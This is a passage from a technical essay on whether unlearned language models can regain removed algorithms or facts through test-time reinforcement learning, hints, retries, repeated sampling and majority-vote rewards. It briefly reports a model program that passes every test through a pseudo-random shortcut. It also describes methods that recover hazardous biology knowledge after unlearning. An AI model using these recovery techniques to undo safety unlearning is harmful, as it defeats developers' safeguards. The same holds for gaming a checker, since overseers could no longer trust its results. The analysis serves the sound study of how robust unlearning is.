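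A model may also fail to learn after its first success. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete text. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.52% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.31% to 0.71%. The models differ in more than their starting rates, but the results show that rare successes may not be enough in a run of limited length.

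### Sharpening or teaching

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new or only makes correct answers it can already sample more frequent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues made the main case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, giving both up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The original models were also already likely to produce the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that training had selected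 this reasoning rather than created it.

A smaller comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64. The write-up calls the answer "decisive", which is too strong for a 30-problem evaluation, where one problem changes pass@64 by 3.3 points.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the most striking counterevidence in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wanted problems whose solutions no model could have memorised, so they turned Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes, into a small programming language with new puzzles. In one family, called HAS, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a close relative of the model that Zhao and colleagues used, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at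 each.

Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 HAS puzzles, holding back 100 for testing, and compared three rewards:

- With a reward only for passing every test, GRPO made no progress.
- With a reward for the share of tests passed, the model improved at first but stopped after about 100 steps, almost never passing every test.
- With the share of tests as a warm-up, followed by a reward only for passing every test, the rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly. The trained model solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

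The denser reward mattered because it distinguished between failures. A program that passes six of ten tests gets a higher advantage than one that passes two, so GRPO can move towards better programs before any is fully correct. Once complete solutions appeared occasionally, the stricter reward could reinforce them. But partial credit alone did not lead to complete solutions. On PREPEND, a harder family, the model never produced a complete solution even with partial credit.

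The scale was much larger than that of the test-time runs. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, so the 450-step plateau alone took about 346,000 rollouts. Spread evenly over 742 puzzles, that is about 466 per puzzle, close to the 480 in the calculation above. But a success on one puzzle could help with all the others, which cannot happen in a run on a single problem.

Partial credit can't help a model that never solves a task if that credit depends on complete solutions. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it never solved. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as did three methods designed to cope with rare rewards. Two of these methods score an intermediate step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed more often,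 so every step scores zero when no attempt succeeds. The tests in Sun and colleagues' experiment did not have this problem, because they could give a program partial credit without a complete solution.

Prakash and Buvanesh did succeed by adding easier examples. When half of the training data came from graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the original task with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Graphs with only two branches, or with very short ones, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on the large graph. Sun and colleagues similarly found that practice on puzzles about colour patterns prepared the model for HAS, while practice on equally hard puzzles about numerical comparison did not.

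Most of the evidence on both sides is compatible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills can bring previously inaccessible solutions within reach, because the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of its steps. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If training on other problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time, even though none of the steps is new to it.

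Average pass@k can also fall after training even when the model has begun to solve some hard problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. This matters for test-time RL because the user may want only one problem solved and not care what the model forgets in the process.

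Part of the disagreement is about what "can already sample" means. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right answer after an astronomical number of attempts. Zero successes in 128 attempts on each HAS puzzle is consistent with a small success rate. But GRPO with the strict reward makes no progress, while a warm-up leads to near-perfect performance, so describing the result as merely sharpening seems strained. I think Sun and colleagues have shown that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not practically solve before, given a graded reward and many related problems.

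### Predictions for an unlearned model

If reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do, test-time RL can recover an algorithm only when the unlearned model still produces it occasionally, whether from memory or by working it out again. A developer could then check the unlearning without any training, by sampling the model many times with the hints an attacker might use. Zhao and colleagues lean towards the sharpening view in the April paper, where they suggest that test-time RL amplified signals that the Strassen hint had made available, rather than creating new reasoning abilities.

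If reinforcement learning can also teach a model algorithms it doesn't know, the frozen model's failure to produce a removed algorithm is less reassuring. Someone with a graded checker, a set of related problems and enough computing power might rebuild the algorithm even if unlearning had removed it. Recovery, particularly after a long run, would then be weaker evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

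The four failures don't favour either view. On either view, we would expect no recovery of Moore Vote or Manacher, because no program earned a reward in their 30 or fewer steps. For KMP and Prim, some programs did earn more reward than others, but rewarding small savings in run time may never lead the model from one algorithm to another.

A better test for Manacher's algorithm would use the kind of reward that worked for Sun and colleagues. The checker could use strings of increasing length and award credit for each one solved in time. The simple method would pass the short strings, a cleverer method would pass the medium ones, and only a method about as fast as Manacher's algorithm would pass the longest. Training would need hundreds of steps and a range of related string problems. If the trained model eventually passed every test, while the frozen model failed with the same number of attempts,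 that would support the teaching view.

However, an unlearned model may be harder to teach than one that never knew the algorithm. Clay and colleagues also trained models to make a target text less likely, using a method much like the gradient ascent in simple unlearning. After this training, none of their four models produced the film quotation in 10,000 samples, either before or after reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward.

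They repeated the experiment with a competition mathematics problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this time adding a reward for reaching any of five intermediate results. The share of correct answers, out of 128 samples, was as follows:

| Reward | Original model | Model trained away from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 0% |
| Correct final answer only | 10.2% | 0% |
| Credit for intermediate results | 92.2% | 0% |

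Partial credit greatly improved the original model, but the suppressed model still did not reach the answer. The suppressed model's average reward did rise to about 0.6, so it was learning to reach the intermediate results. It may have been able to do much of the mathematics while avoiding the one answer that its earlier training had penalised. An unlearned model could fail in the same way, so failing to recover a capability with test-time RL does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

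## The same test repeated without weight updates

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper that covers 20 algorithms, twice as many as in April. Every recovery rate in the revision comes from a frozen model. It omits the test-time RL experiment without explanation, and its only reference to the subject is a citation of Yuksekgonul and colleagues in the related work.

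They unlearned each algorithm in three models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and Google's Gemma-4-12B. The April training experiment also used the first of these. They ran 128 trials per hint level on each unlearned model, with up to 20 rounds per trial.

### Strassen's algorithm with frozen weights

With the step-by-step hint, the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the Strassen task in 32 of 128 trials (25%). In April, the same model had failed all 128 trials with the same level of hint. If its true success rate had been 25% then, the chance of 128 failures in a row would have been about 10⁻¹⁶, so luck can't explain the difference. The unlearned Gemma model did much better than Qwen.

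| Model | Original, no hint | Original, step-by-step hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0% | 38.3% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 60.9% | 62.5% | 88.3% |

Several things changed between the two versions of the paper, and any of them could have affected the result:

| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step hint for Strassen | Algorithm's name and pseudocode with the seven products | No name; the seven products plus detailed advice on writing a fast program |
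| Judge during unlearning | No rule about core logic | Penalises any correct account of the core mechanism, even without the name |
| Conditions for reward during unlearning | No knowledge shown, no garbled names, readable | No knowledge shown, readable |
| Time limit | Not stated for Strassen | Reference program's time plus 0.1 seconds |
| Rounds per trial | 30 | 20 |

Zhao and colleagues also changed the unlearning data. The hint still looks like the most probable cause of the higher success rate, since a stricter judge and fewer rounds should have made recovery harder. The October hint includes instructions to stop splitting at blocks of size 32 and multiply those blocks in the ordinary way. It also gives the loop order and lists which values to cache. A model that can state the seven products can still easily get these details wrong and write a program that is correct but too slow.

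The missing name may also have helped. If the April model failed because it had learned to avoid the subject whenever "Strassen" appeared, a hint without that word would not trigger the avoidance. An easy test would be to add the name to the October hint and run the 128 trials again. A fall from 25% to nearly zero would suggest that the name triggers avoidance, while no change would suggest that the programming advice made the difference.

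The April and October models also have different weights, since they came from different runs with different rewards. Zhao and colleagues had limited computing power, so they ran the unlearning only once for each combination of model and algorithm and do not know how much the results vary between runs. Differences between the models, rather than the hint, could therefore explain part of the gap.

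The October result shows that recovery does not require weight updates. The April experiment had suggested that it did, because reinforcement learning produced working programs for five of the eight variants after the frozen model had failed. The new model also had a forgetting rate of 100%, and someone with the better hint would need about four trials on average to get a working program from it. The April experiment can still support the narrower claim that training helped a model use a hint that was not enough by itself, but even this is uncertain without a frozen model that gets the same number of attempts. For anyone who already knows the algorithm, adding a few lines of programming advice is also far easier than running reinforcement learning.

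The 25.0% and the five out of eight are not directly comparable. If each variant had 16 trials, the 32 successes could all come from two variants or be spread over all eight. But the higher success rate would change what test-time RL has to do. If one rollout succeeds only a tenth as often as a whole trial, which may include 20 submissions, a batch of 64 rollouts would still contain one or two correct programs on average, so GRPO would have something to reinforce almost from the beginning. Training would probably make the model more reliable at something it could already do before the first update.

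Gemma wrote the program more often after unlearning (88.3%) than before (62.5%), which is harder to explain. The original model may have relied partly on its own memory of Strassen's method and ignored some of the advice about speed, while the unlearned model followed the hint literally. The improvement could also be due to chance, since there was only one unlearning run. Either way, Gemma's result is evidence against the idea that unlearning an algorithm generally destroys the ability to implement it from a description. Qwen's fall from 38.3% to 25.0% suggests some damage, though it kept about two thirds of its original success rate.

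### How far hints close the gap

The Strassen result fits a broader pattern across the 20 algorithms. These are the average recovery rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Hint | Original model | Unlearned models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 30.1% | 50.6 |
| General idea | 77.8% | 38.8% | 39.0 |
| Step by step | 79.3% | 72.5% | 6.8 |

Without a hint, unlearning had a large effect. Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the three models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered ten, and since its average over all 20 was 30.1%, its average over those ten was about 60%. Some algorithms therefore came back easily while others never did. Zhao and colleagues observe that those that came back tend to have a simple structure or a simple core idea.

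The step-by-step hint removes most of the difference, so any test-time RL run with such a hint starts from a model that, on average, already does almost as well as the original. The results without hints are the relevant ones if unlearning is meant to stop a model from explaining a method to somebody who doesn't know it. Unlearning did little here to stop the model from carrying out a published method.

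More detailed hints can lower the success rate. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the task for the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs, in 44.5% of trials without a hint. Its success rate fell to 10.2% with the general idea and to 1.6% with step-by-step instructions. Zhao and colleagues think that detailed hints lead the model to implement the description instead of recalling a method it knows, which gives it more chances to misread a step or exceed the time limit. A fair baseline for test-time RL should therefore include trials with several different hints and trials with none.

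As with Gemma, the unlearned model sometimes beats the original. With step-by-step hints, Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform, which undoes a text rearrangement used in compression, in 37.5% of trials after unlearning and 0.8% before. For Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once, the figures were 18.8% and 0%. The model probably didn't learn these algorithms by being trained to forget them, so an original model's low score is not always a good measure of what it knows either.

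Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on the models' capacity to invent such algorithms, because unlearning may leave some knowledge behind and a model could recover an algorithm by remembering it. But the judge penalised fresh derivations as well as recall, so unlearning can also suppress invention, and the models' ability to invent could be higher than the recovery rate. For a developer worried about what others could get out of the model, the recovery rate is closer to a lower bound, since a better hint, more attempts or further training might recover more.

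The recovery rates exclude some false successes that an automatic checker would reward during training. For the Moore Vote task, one of Gemma's programs used a fixed number to generate a sequence of 64 list positions, then checked whether the element at each position was the majority element. The program passed every test, but someone who knows the sequence can construct a list on which it fails. Zhao and colleagues did not count it as a recovery.

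### Feedback and thought collapse

After each failed submission, a language model called a "generative verifier" gives the model feedback, which must not mention the correct solution. By default, the model acts as its own verifier.

Without this feedback, the models' answers got shorter from round to round. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse", which is unrelated to collapse during training because no weights change. The models tended to consider several approaches early on, but their later answers contained fewer ideas, and they sometimes blamed the test. In one trial, a Qwen3-4B-Thinking model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm submitted Bellman-Ford, a slower method for finding shortest paths, which exceeded the time limit. By round 10 the model had concluded that the time requirement must be a mistake. In round 20 it wrote that it was "done trying" and submitted Bellman-Ford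 again.

Feedback made success more frequent, but it did not increase the number of algorithms recovered:

| Feedback to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no hint | Average recovery rate | Share of the 20 algorithms recovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 50% |
| From the model itself | 30.1% | 50% |
| From DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model | 36.6% | 50% |

More rounds did not help with this either. With 128 trials, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered no algorithm in later rounds that it had not also recovered in the first round of some trial. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends mostly on a trial's initial approach, which later rounds refine rather than replace. If so, fresh attempts are a better use of computing power than longer conversations, at least for finding out whether a model can recover an algorithm. They are also the natural comparison for test-time RL, which relies on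 large batches of fresh attempts.

In one successful trial from the printed transcripts, the Dijkstra-unlearned model first treated every link as having length one, and then tried Bellman-Ford. The verifier's feedback was that this takes too long on dense networks. In the next round the model proposed repeatedly scanning the unprocessed points for the nearest one, which is Dijkstra's algorithm, and passed. The model may simply have remembered the algorithm, since its forgetting rate was 72.1%, the lowest of the 20 for this model.

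In a failed trial, the model came close to the same answer in round 10. It considered using a priority queue to process points in order of their current distance, which is a standard way to implement Dijkstra's algorithm, but dismissed the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm" and submitted Bellman-Ford. It dismissed the idea in almost the same way in the trial that ended in thought collapse. During unlearning, the judge had penalised answers to shortest-path questions if they suggested a priority queue or Prim's algorithm. Two transcripts are not much evidence, but this is what one would expect if the model still had the idea and had learned to reject it.

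### Retries against other unlearning methods

Retries and feedback can also bring back factual knowledge after unlearning with more common methods. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology, using multiple-choice questions with four options. In one condition, they asked the model to reconsider its answer without telling it whether the answer was right. In another, they told the model when it was wrong and excluded its previous choice, leaving three options. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were as follows:

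| Version | First answer correct | Correct after reconsidering | Correct among three options, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 33% |

After gradient ascent, the model's first answers were no better than guesses, so the unlearning would look completely successful on an ordinary test. Yet the model got two thirds of the questions right when it could no longer pick its first choice, which guessing can't explain. (The original model does worse in that column because only the questions it found hard are left.) Three of the other unlearned models had the same first-round score, 24.90%, which suggests they may have been picking the same letter every time. If so, the unlearning changed how they answer but left much of their knowledge intact.

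The model unlearned with RMU, the activation-scrambling method, recovered much less than the others. But when told that its answer was wrong, it changed the answer in only 17.6% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the original model. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than deeper removal. When they increased the strength of the other methods, those models also recovered less and almost stopped changing their answers. Because the test depends on models responding to feedback, a low recovery rate in a model that hardly responds is weak evidence about the knowledge in its weights.

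Sampling alone, without any feedback, can be enough. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, criticise the usual practice of testing an unlearned model with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token. They sampled many answers and scored each from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten information it revealed. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

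$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big]$$

If the scores are only 0 or 1, this is the same as pass@k, with a leak counting as success. Leakage rose sharply with k for almost all the methods tested. The paper explains that greedy decoding never picks the first token of the forgotten answer, but random sampling sometimes does, and the model then often completes the answer with high confidence.

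However, repeated sampling needs its own control. One of their examples is a news story about the renumbering of bus route 666. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant answers under greedy decoding and the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples. A model retrained without the story did the same. A number close to 666 is a fairly natural guess, so the correct answer does not show that the unlearned models remembered anything. A single success is more informative for a complete Strassen program, which is much harder to guess.

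Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose repeatedly sampling the model's answers during unlearning and adding the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictional authors, this reduced leakage to almost zero even with 128 samples. The reduction was less complete on news articles. This suggests that developers can make retries less effective by training against them, though a test-time RL run may use far more than 128 samples.

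### Zero recovery with the knowledge intact

In the October paper, Zhao and colleagues also tried to stop models from using an algorithm they had not unlearned. They collected the tokens that a model uses to begin the names of relevant algorithms, including misspellings, and set the probability of those tokens to zero during generation. They blocked 42 tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The weights did not change, so the model kept all of its knowledge.

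Across four models, average recovery without hints fell by 23.2 percentage points, and the drop was much larger for some algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had solved the Stoer-Wagner task, finding the lowest-weight set of edges whose removal splits a network in two, in 69.5% of trials, and Gemma-4-12B had solved it in 93.0%. With the names blocked, neither model solved it in 128 trials. Gemma's success on the Strassen task fell from 60.9% to 0.8%, or one trial.

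Zhao and colleagues conclude that the names serve as cues for retrieving the algorithms. Some of the decline may instead come from blocking single-letter tokens such as "D" and "K", which also occur in other words and in code. But scores on LiveCodeBench fell by only 3.7 points on average, far too little to explain a drop from 93% to zero. A frozen model can therefore fail 128 times in a row at a task its weights fully support, only because it can't write a few words.

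## Rewards from majority vote when no checker exists

Zhao and colleagues could train on the Strassen task because a program checked every answer. Someone trying to recover a removed fact usually has no such program, since writing one would require knowing the fact. The best-known way to train without a checker is TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in April 2025. (Despite its name, it is only one form of test-time RL.) TTRL replaces the checker with a majority vote among the model's own answers. On an unlearned model, this could easily reward refusals, because the most common answer may be a refusal.

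### How TTRL works

For each question, TTRL goes through the following steps:

1. Sample 64 answers from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each and take the most common one as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the 64 for training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the weights with GRPO.
5. When the question comes up again, sample and vote again with the updated model.

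The label can therefore change during training. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Zuo and colleagues ran 80 passes over the questions, and the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. They trained separately on each benchmark and found gains for most models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (easier competition) | MATH-500 | GPQA (science, multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
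| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The original model's majority answers provide the first labels, but the trained model can exceed their accuracy. On AMC, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 percentage points higher with single answers than the original model did with a majority vote over 16. On MATH-500, TTRL performed nearly as well as training on the true answers.

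The gains were smaller on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each part, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest part and by 17 on the hardest. They conclude that TTRL fails when the model doesn't already know enough about the task. This suggests that TTRL may struggle to restore a capability that unlearning has really removed.

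### Why wrong labels can still help

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, majority vote chose the right label for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. So when the label was wrong, most wrong answers still differed from it and correctly got zero reward.

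The 92% overstates how good the reward is. Suppose that out of 16 rollouts, three give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and the other 11 are all wrong in different ways. The repeated wrong answer wins the vote, but 11 of the 16 rewards are still correct. With GRPO, the three rollouts with the voted answer each get an advantage of +2.08 and all the others, including the two right ones, get −0.48, so the update makes only the voted wrong answer more likely.

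*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. Each training step combines updates from many questions, and the paper found that a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore hardly matters unless many wrong labels shift the model in the same direction. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

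They also corrupted true labels and measured how well the resulting update agreed with the uncorrupted one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Agreement stayed at about 1 when they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a fixed rule based on answer length. When they flipped 31% by that rule, the update pointed slightly the wrong way. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips.

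Even so, true labels worked better than voted ones over a whole run. After 20 steps, the share of MATH-500 problems with a correct majority answer had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with true ones. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many questions share the same error, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors add up. Test-time RL on a single problem is the extreme case, because there are no other questions with correct labels to offset a wrong one.

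### When the vote misleads

A vote can be wrong for two reasons, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate mathematically. Majority bias means that the answer the model gives most often in the long run is wrong. Sampling variation means that a limited number of rollouts happens to produce a different winner from the long-run one. For a question with two possible answers, the chance U of a wrong label is

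$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V$$

where B is 1 if the long-run majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the sample disagrees with the long-run majority. More rollouts reduce V but do nothing about B. If the model is right 60% of the time, the vote is wrong about 21% of the time with 15 rollouts and about 5% of the time with 63. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same increase makes the vote wrong more often, from about 79% to about 95%.

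Wang and colleagues point out that majority bias generally can't be detected without outside information, because a wrong answer that wins decisively looks just like a right one. Their proposed training method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, which helps only with sampling variation.

Plain TTRL also looks less reliable in their experiments. They ran it on five models and six benchmarks and reported each run's final score rather than its best. Of the 30 runs, 23 improved on the original model, four did worse, and three collapsed, which they define as breaking down before the final checkpoint. In one case, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, almost none of the voted labels were correct at any point. The rollouts still became nearly unanimous, and accuracy fell to zero.

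A model's average score can rise during training even as it gets worse at some problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked performance on each problem through training and found that 44.5% of problems were already reliably solvable at the start, 21.6% were solved less reliably after training, and only 0.7% were newly learned. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the problems, although its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems it ended up failing, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never in the last third.

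This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues, who found that training corrected 13 of 66 wrong majority answers on difficult problems the model had not trained on. But the majority answer can become right without the model gaining a new ability, if the right answer was already a common runner-up. *TRUER* (2026) reports that when the majority vote is wrong, the right answer is often among 32 samples. Both results fit the view that TTRL mostly makes better use of what a model can already do, known as the sharpening view in the broader debate about reinforcement learning.

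### When most answers are refusals

Nobody seems to have published a test of majority-vote training on an unlearned model, so the following is an inference from how the reward works. Suppose such a model is asked a short-answer question, such as how many block multiplications Strassen's method needs. Of 16 rollouts, 12 end in "I don't know", three give a wrong number and one gives the correct answer, seven.

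The unlearning that Zhao and colleagues used began with fine-tuning on refusals, so refusals are likely to be the majority answer afterwards. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) warns more generally that rewards in GRPO-based unlearning can push a model towards new shortcuts, and recommends measuring refusals separately from whether the model has lost the target knowledge.

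If refusals count as answers, "I don't know" wins the vote. Each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58, and each of the other four rollouts gets −1.73, whether it is right or wrong. The update therefore makes refusals more common and the correct answer rarer, while rewards from a checker would have had the opposite effect.

The next vote is even more likely to go to the refusal. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most common answer converges to 1, whether or not it is right. Once all 16 rollouts refuse, every advantage is zero, so further training on this question can't reverse this. A forgetting probe would show deeper forgetting, but the weights might still contain the answer. More generally, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that such training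 amplifies behaviour the model already shows.

Sampling more answers would not help. If the model refuses 75% of the time, the chance that refusals fail to win the vote is at most 13.5% with 16 rollouts and 0.03% with 64, according to Wang and colleagues' formula for sampling variation. Other questions might not help either, because the wrong label would be the same refusal for every question about the algorithm. In ordinary TTRL, the wrong labels differ from question to question and largely cancel out.

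The majority vote depends heavily on how the software handles refusals. The published pseudocode for TTRL extracts an answer from every rollout and counts them all. If the extractor returns the same empty value whenever it finds no number, 12 differently worded refusals count as votes for the same answer.

Suppose instead that the software ignores refusals in the vote and gives them zero reward. The outcome now depends on whether the three wrong answers agree:

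| Case | Winner of the vote | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count | "I don't know" | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Refusals ignored, wrong answers agree | The wrong answer | −0.48 | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| Refusals ignored, wrong answers all differ | One of four tied answers | −0.26 | +3.87 if picked, otherwise −0.26 | +3.87 if picked, otherwise −0.26 |
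| Checker instead of a vote | (none) | −0.26 | −0.26 | +3.87 |

Leaving refusals out of the vote makes the model more willing to answer. But if the wrong answers agree, the model learns the wrong answer, and if all the answers differ, the right one has only a one in four chance of being picked. Recovery is likely only if the right answer is the most common one among the rollouts that don't refuse. That could well happen if unlearning had only taught the model to avoid the subject. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the remaining answers would be guesses, and training on the vote would make the model confident in a wrong one.

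Even a reward based on true answers can encourage refusals. A common scheme for teaching models to admit ignorance gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. *TIAR* (2026) points out that refusing then has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. In the example, one of the four attempted answers is right, so answering scores −0.5 on average. Anyone trying to recover a capability should score refusals as failures, as an ordinary test suite does.

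Refusals are less of a problem when the task is to write a program. In the printed transcripts from Zhao and colleagues, the unlearned models kept submitting programs, usually with a slower algorithm. But voting on the program text is of little use, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Voting on the programs' outputs would not steer the model toward Strassen's algorithm, because ordinary matrix multiplication is slower but gives the same output and would earn the same reward.

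### Tool-checked votes and other repairs

The most direct way to correct a majority bias is to bring in outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a second language model that turns each rollout's reasoning into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the rollout's answer. If they match, the rollout gets extra votes, five in the best setting. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7% before training, 15.8% after plain TTRL and 20.8% with the tool-checked vote. The method beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

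The checks changed the winning answer for only 5.4% of the questions on AIME 2024 and 12.9% on MATH-500. They were also only 73.2% accurate for this model, which is why Liao and colleagues add votes for verified rollouts instead of discarding the others. The improvement was much larger on logic puzzles, which an exact solver can check. Plain TTRL lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the tool-checked version raised it to 78.5%.

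In the refusal example, extra votes would not be enough, because the single right answer would have only five votes after passing the check, against 12 for "I don't know". If the software also ignored refusals and no wrong answer passed, the right answer would win by five votes to three. But if the three wrong answers agreed and one passed by mistake, the wrong answer would have seven votes. It is also unclear what program could check a fact like the number of multiplications, unless the second model already knows Strassen's method.

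Other fixes use only the model's own answers. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, criticize majority vote because a right answer with four votes gets no reward if a wrong one has seven. They reward every answer in proportion to its share of the rollouts, adjusted for how uncertain the model was while writing it, and add a bonus for rare answers written with confidence. This raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 19.8%, nearly as large a gain as the tool checks gave. But if the model is equally certain about all its answers, the more common answer still earns the higher reward, so frequent refusals would still earn more than rare correct answers.

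Lin and colleagues also reward runner-up answers, but only those with at least a quarter of the votes, so an answer with one vote in 16 gets no reward. *CoRE* (2026) looks for smaller groups of answers that are coherent and confident. This may work well for mathematics, but refusals from a model trained to refuse are probably coherent and confident too.

### Familiarity with the task

If majority-vote training raises an unlearned model's score, the forgotten knowledge may have returned, or the model may just have become better at taking the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) shows how large the second effect can be. Wang and Heckel first train a model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format, and then run TTRL on the benchmark.

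Published fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average lead of 27.07% over the original model in mathematics. After Wang and Heckel gave all of them this same training, the lead almost disappeared. An even more extreme case is Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500:

| Model | Published score | Score after the two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned version (Oat-Zero-3B) | 50.0% | 46.3% |
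| Gap in percentage points | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The original model is unlikely to have learned to solve two fifths of MATH-500 from one worked question and its own votes. Most of this ability must have been there already, hidden by problems such as not presenting answers properly. Familiarity does not explain every difference, though, because models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which were trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

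Memorising the test questions does not explain the gains either. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, the scores on the two halves were almost the same.

The first stage can be essential. On a clinical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained by vote alone answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, and its accuracy averaged 25% across the four diagnoses. This is the closest published parallel to the refusal example, because a default answer won the vote and training made it nearly universal.

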